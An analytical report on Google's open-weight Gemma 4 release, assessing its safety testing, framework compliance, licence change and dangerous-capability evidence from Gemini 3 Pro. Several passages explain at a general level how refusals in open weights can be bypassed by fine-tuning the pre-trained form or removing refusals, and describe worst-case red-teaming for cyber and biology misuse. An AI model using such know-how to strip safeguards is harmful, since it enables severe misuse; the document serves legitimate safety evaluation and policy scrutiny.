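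Google says that Gemma 4 went through the same rigorous safety evaluations as its Gemini models. If these include the tests Google runs on Gemini for each CCL, the company has results it could publish, at least in summary. If they are only the content-policy tests, they give no assurance about severe misuse. The Gemma Team also says that it balances development speed with targeted safety testing and upholds the commitments in the Frontier Safety Framework, citing the Framework's 2024 announcement although Google had since published three newer versions. Google used almost the same sentence for Gemma 3, but there it had explained what the testing targeted and why.

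Google may see a separate report as unnecessary. After criticism of its brief model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a spokesperson said the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family", according to Fortune. Kevin Bankson, an AI governance expert, worried that Google might then stop publishing results for specialised versions of its models, which can behave quite differently from the originals. The concern applies at least as much to Gemma, which is a separate line of models. In late July 2026, Google DeepMind's page of safety reports still listed only the one on Gemini 3 Pro.

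### What "without safety filters" means

Google says it tested Gemma 4 "without safety filters" to assess the models' inherent capabilities. Leaving out the filters was the right choice, since a downloaded copy does not include them. But this testing was much weaker than OpenAI's worst-case testing of gpt-oss, because the refusals trained into Gemma 4's weights were still there. A low rate of policy violations may mean only that those refusals worked, as with the unmodified gpt-oss in OpenAI's biology test.

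Users of Gemma 4 may not need to remove refusals, because Google published each model in both instruction-tuned and pre-trained forms, and the pre-trained form has not learned to refuse. Content-safety results for the instruction-tuned form are therefore weak evidence about the pre-trained one. A pre-trained model only continues text and is awkward to use, but anyone can fine-tune it on ordinary questions and answers to get an assistant with no refusal training. Google had a good reason to publish such models in 2024, when it hoped they would encourage safety research and work on how models function internally. A thorough worst-case test would include both forms.

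Google also gives little information about protection that might last after the weights are released. It filtered child sexual abuse material and certain personal information out of the Gemma 4 training data, and it also filtered for quality and safety in line with its policies. It does not say whether it removed hazardous biology material, how much material it removed overall, or whether it tested how easily fine-tuning could restore what the filter took out. Without these details, an outsider has to assume that Gemma 4 has no lasting protection.

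### Comparison with other open models

Google dropped its usual statement about added risk when it released Gemma 4. For the first generation, it had argued that the release would have a negligible effect on overall risk because people could already use larger systems, and it did not limit the comparison to open ones. For Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, it referred specifically to larger open models, which are the better baseline for an open release. Google did not publish evidence for either release that those larger models were equally dangerous.

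The Gemma Team does compare Gemma 4's general performance with that of other open models. It uses Arena, a site that scores models by having people choose between two anonymous answers. As of 19 June 2026, the largest Gemma 4 model scored 1451. Seven open-weight entries ranked above it, all from Chinese developers, and the highest, Z.AI's GLM 5.1, scored 1475. Under the usual formula for such scores, that 24-point gap means people would prefer Gemma 4's answer to GLM 5.1's about 47% of the time.

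Google could have built a reasonable marginal-risk argument on these figures, because its model did not advance the frontier of open models in general ability. But Arena measures which answers people prefer, and that is a crude guide to dangerous skills. Gemma 4 leads the largest Gemma 3 model by 85 points on Arena, so people would prefer its answers about 62% of the time, yet its score on the science questions doubled. Two models with similar Arena scores could therefore differ widely in biology or hacking ability.

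Gemma 4 is also much smaller than its rivals. The smallest of the seven models above it has 744 billion parameters, 24 times as many as the largest Gemma 4 model. Storing Gemma 4's weights at lower precision reduces the memory they need from 64 gigabytes to about 19, so someone with a powerful home computer can run the model. Few people can run the Chinese models on their own equipment, so Gemma 4 could add risk even though larger models are already public. Small groups with little money, which Google's CBRN level covers, would gain most from it. Its small size also makes Gemma 4 useful to a school or a small clinic, so size is not a reason to withhold the model, but Google should have included it in its comparison.

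The comparison with gpt-oss is awkward for Google. A chart on Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma 4*, shows the largest Gemma 4 model scoring 97 points higher on Arena than gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had tried to turn the weaker model into a weapon, published the results and asked outsiders to review the method. Gemma 4 may have added less risk at its release than gpt-oss did, because it came out eight months later, when stronger open models were available, but Google did not make that argument.

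### Benefits and staged access

Google says it will share Gemma models only when it is confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". This test is stricter than the open-release exception in the Framework, which requires only that the benefits outweigh the risks. It also applies to every Gemma model, including those that have not reached a capability level. But the Gemma Team does not show how Gemma 4 passed the test. It says only in general terms that openness can spread the benefits of AI across society, and that developers must weigh this against malicious use.

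Google explained the benefits of open weights more fully for the first generation of Gemma than for Gemma 4. It expected them to lower costs for startups and independent developers, and to let people adapt a model to their own needs. In its Gemma 4 blog post, Google adds examples such as automated state licensing in Ukraine and a project covering India's 22 official languages. It also emphasises that organisations can run the model privately on their own machines.

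These are worthwhile uses, but people achieved the existing ones with earlier Gemma models. They support publishing open models in general, but are weaker evidence for the benefit of moving from Gemma 3 to a much more capable Gemma 4. The blog post doesn't discuss misuse. A useful account would identify what people could do with Gemma 4 that they couldn't do with existing open models, and compare that with the additional danger.

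This matters less if Gemma 4 is below every capability level, as it probably is. Under the Framework, the risk of severe harm is then acceptable, and Google doesn't need to weigh it against the benefits. But if Google ever has to rely on the open-release exception, its reasoning for Gemma 4 would not be an adequate example to follow.

Google published the weights of four sizes at once, and its reports mention no earlier period of restricted access. In 2024 it had suggested staggering releases as capabilities advanced. The case for staggering Gemma 4's release was modest because stronger open models were already available, but giving outside testers a month of access first would have had little downside.

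### What the Apache licence changed

Gemma 4 is the first Gemma generation released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Anyone can use, alter and sell the model, and the main condition is that they keep certain notices when they pass it on. Earlier Gemma models came with Google's own terms, which required users to follow a policy on prohibited uses. In the blog post, Google presents the change as freeing developers from "prescriptive terms of service".

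The change makes almost no difference to a determined attacker, who would have ignored Google's earlier terms too.

The change to Apache 2.0 makes more difference to identifiable companies. Suppose someone built a commercial harassment tool on an earlier Gemma model. Google could have told the seller and any company hosting the tool that it broke the terms, and could have taken legal action. Apache 2.0 does not prohibit harmful uses, so if the tool were built on Gemma 4, Google would have to rely on other grounds, such as a law against harassment or the host's own rules. Google also cannot withdraw permission to use Gemma 4 because it dislikes how someone uses the model.

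In return, users get legal certainty. A hospital or government agency can build on Gemma 4 without having its lawyers interpret a Google policy or worrying that Google will later object to a legitimate use. This is a fair exchange for a model with little dangerous ability. It mainly weakens efforts to stop ordinary abuse by businesses.

Google still publishes guidance on responsible use and gives people a way to report misuse. The Gemma Team says it remains committed to monitoring how people use the models. But Google can see only public variants, user reports and whatever companies choose to share.

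### Whether the Framework required a fuller test

Google may have complied fully with its Framework without testing Gemma 4 against any CCL. In version 3.1, even a lighter check is optional for models that are not at the frontier, since Google says only that it "may" run one. That version came out fifteen days after the first Gemma 4 models, but it was in force when Google added the 12-billion-parameter model in June.

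The lighter check is based on a model's origin, size, input types and general benchmark scores. Anyone can roughly apply it to Gemma 4. The model's small size suggests low risk. The sharp rises in its science and coding scores are more worrying, and so is its origin, since Google DeepMind built it with research and technology from Gemini 3. Together, these facts justify at least running Google's automated tests for dangerous capabilities. Google may well have run them, but it has not published the results.

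The word "may" gives Google discretion at the point where a small model becomes risky. Google can keep every Gemma model well behind the latest Gemini and so treat the whole family as not at the frontier, even if the open models eventually become as capable as an earlier Gemini that needed testing. A fixed capability level should apply to any model that reaches it, so whether Google must test a model should depend on how close the model might be to that level, not on how far it trails Google's best model.

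### What the Gemini results imply for Gemma

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the best available evidence about Gemma 4, because Gemma 4 draws on research from the Gemini 3 generation. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached a CCL in any of the three misuse domains.

For CBRN threats, Google used multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and asked experts to try to get useful help from the model at each stage of an attack. The experts compared its answers with what they could find on the web. The model mostly saved them time, and its answers lacked the detail that people with low to medium resources would need. Outside testers similarly found that the model gave trained users some help in chemistry and biology, but it helped less trained users little and sometimes hindered them.

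Google tested cyber attack skills with two sets of challenges. The older set tests single skills, such as exploiting a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of its 12 hardest tasks, while Gemini 2.5 models solved 6. The newer set has 13 simulated attacks with several stages, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. It therefore met the alert threshold but not the CCL, and Google kept its cyber mitigations in place as a precaution.

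For harmful manipulation, Google ran a study with 610 people. Some talked to a chatbot, and the others read flashcards with arguments on the same topic. On most measures, the chatbot changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did. Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly better at this than Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not come near the alert threshold.

Under the rule of thumb from Gemma 3, these findings should cover Gemma 4 if it is weaker than Gemini 3 Pro in every dangerous domain. It probably is, so the version Google published was likely below every CCL. This is less certain for versions other people could make, because fine-tuning and later tools could add capability, and the Gemini findings don't show that the gap below each CCL is wide enough to allow for that.

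That gap matters most for cyber attacks, where Gemini 3 Pro was already inside Google's safety margin. How much further Gemma 4 is from the threshold depends on how much less capable it is than Gemini 3 Pro. Google could have measured this difference by giving Gemma 4 the same 12 challenges, as it did in 2024 when it gave Gemma 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same puzzles. Google's decision to keep mitigations on Gemini 3 Pro is less reassuring for Gemma 4, because users can run Gemma 4 without any.

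The Gemini report also doesn't test for the CBRN Tracked Capability Level, because Google added that level five months later. Gemini 3 Pro's help was too limited to cause additional harm at a severe scale, but that doesn't rule out harm at the lower, significant scale. If the assurance for Gemma 4 rests on the Gemini 3 Pro results, it has the same gap.

The analysis needs to be finished before an open release, as an earlier Gemini model shows. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN level, and it took further work to conclude that the model had not. In the meantime, Google could apply safeguards to the hosted model, which it could not have done with published weights.

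Google has also revised its alert thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think met the one for CBRN, but Gemini 3 Pro did not meet the revised one, even though it scored better on some laboratory biology questions. Google says the newer method is better calibrated to real-world harm, which may be right, since answering questions is only part of carrying out an attack. But the new calibration is recent and more lenient, so it is a weak basis for deciding that an open model is safe to release.

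### When a Gemma model might reach a threshold

Google's strongest closed model, Gemini 4 Argon, is now closer to the critical capability levels (CCLs). When Google announced it in September 2026, the company could not rule out that it was approaching the CCLs for cyber attacks and biological information, and it gave vetted cyber defenders access first. Less than a year earlier, Google had shown that Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the newer cyber challenges.

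Gemma 4 came out less than five months after the Gemini 3 Pro report. If Google used Argon's research in an open model on the same schedule, that model could appear in early 2027. One interval is weak evidence for a schedule, and a model small enough for a home computer would not have all of Argon's abilities. But small models quickly catch up with older, larger ones. The Gemma Team reports that the smallest Gemma 4 model, with about 2 billion effective parameters, roughly matches the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from a year earlier.

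Cyber security seems the most likely area for a future Gemma model to reach a threshold. Gemini models have met the alert threshold there since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google wants each Gemma generation to be better at programming and at carrying out long tasks with tools. Attackers need the same skills, and filtering the training data is less useful for cyber security than for biology.

If such a model met only the cyber alert threshold, Google would draw up a response plan. The Framework says mitigations will be central to most of these plans, but an open model would lose almost all of them on release. If Google could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL, it would follow its practice of treating the model as though it had, and the Framework's two conditions for accepting a risk would then apply.

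Before releasing the weights, Google could let a small group of trusted testers use the model. The Framework allows low-risk deployments like this without a full capability assessment if the company's reviewers accept the remaining risk. The testers could remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it for cyber attacks and run it on the challenges Google already uses for Gemini. Google could then publish the results beside those of its closed models, as it did for Gemma 2.
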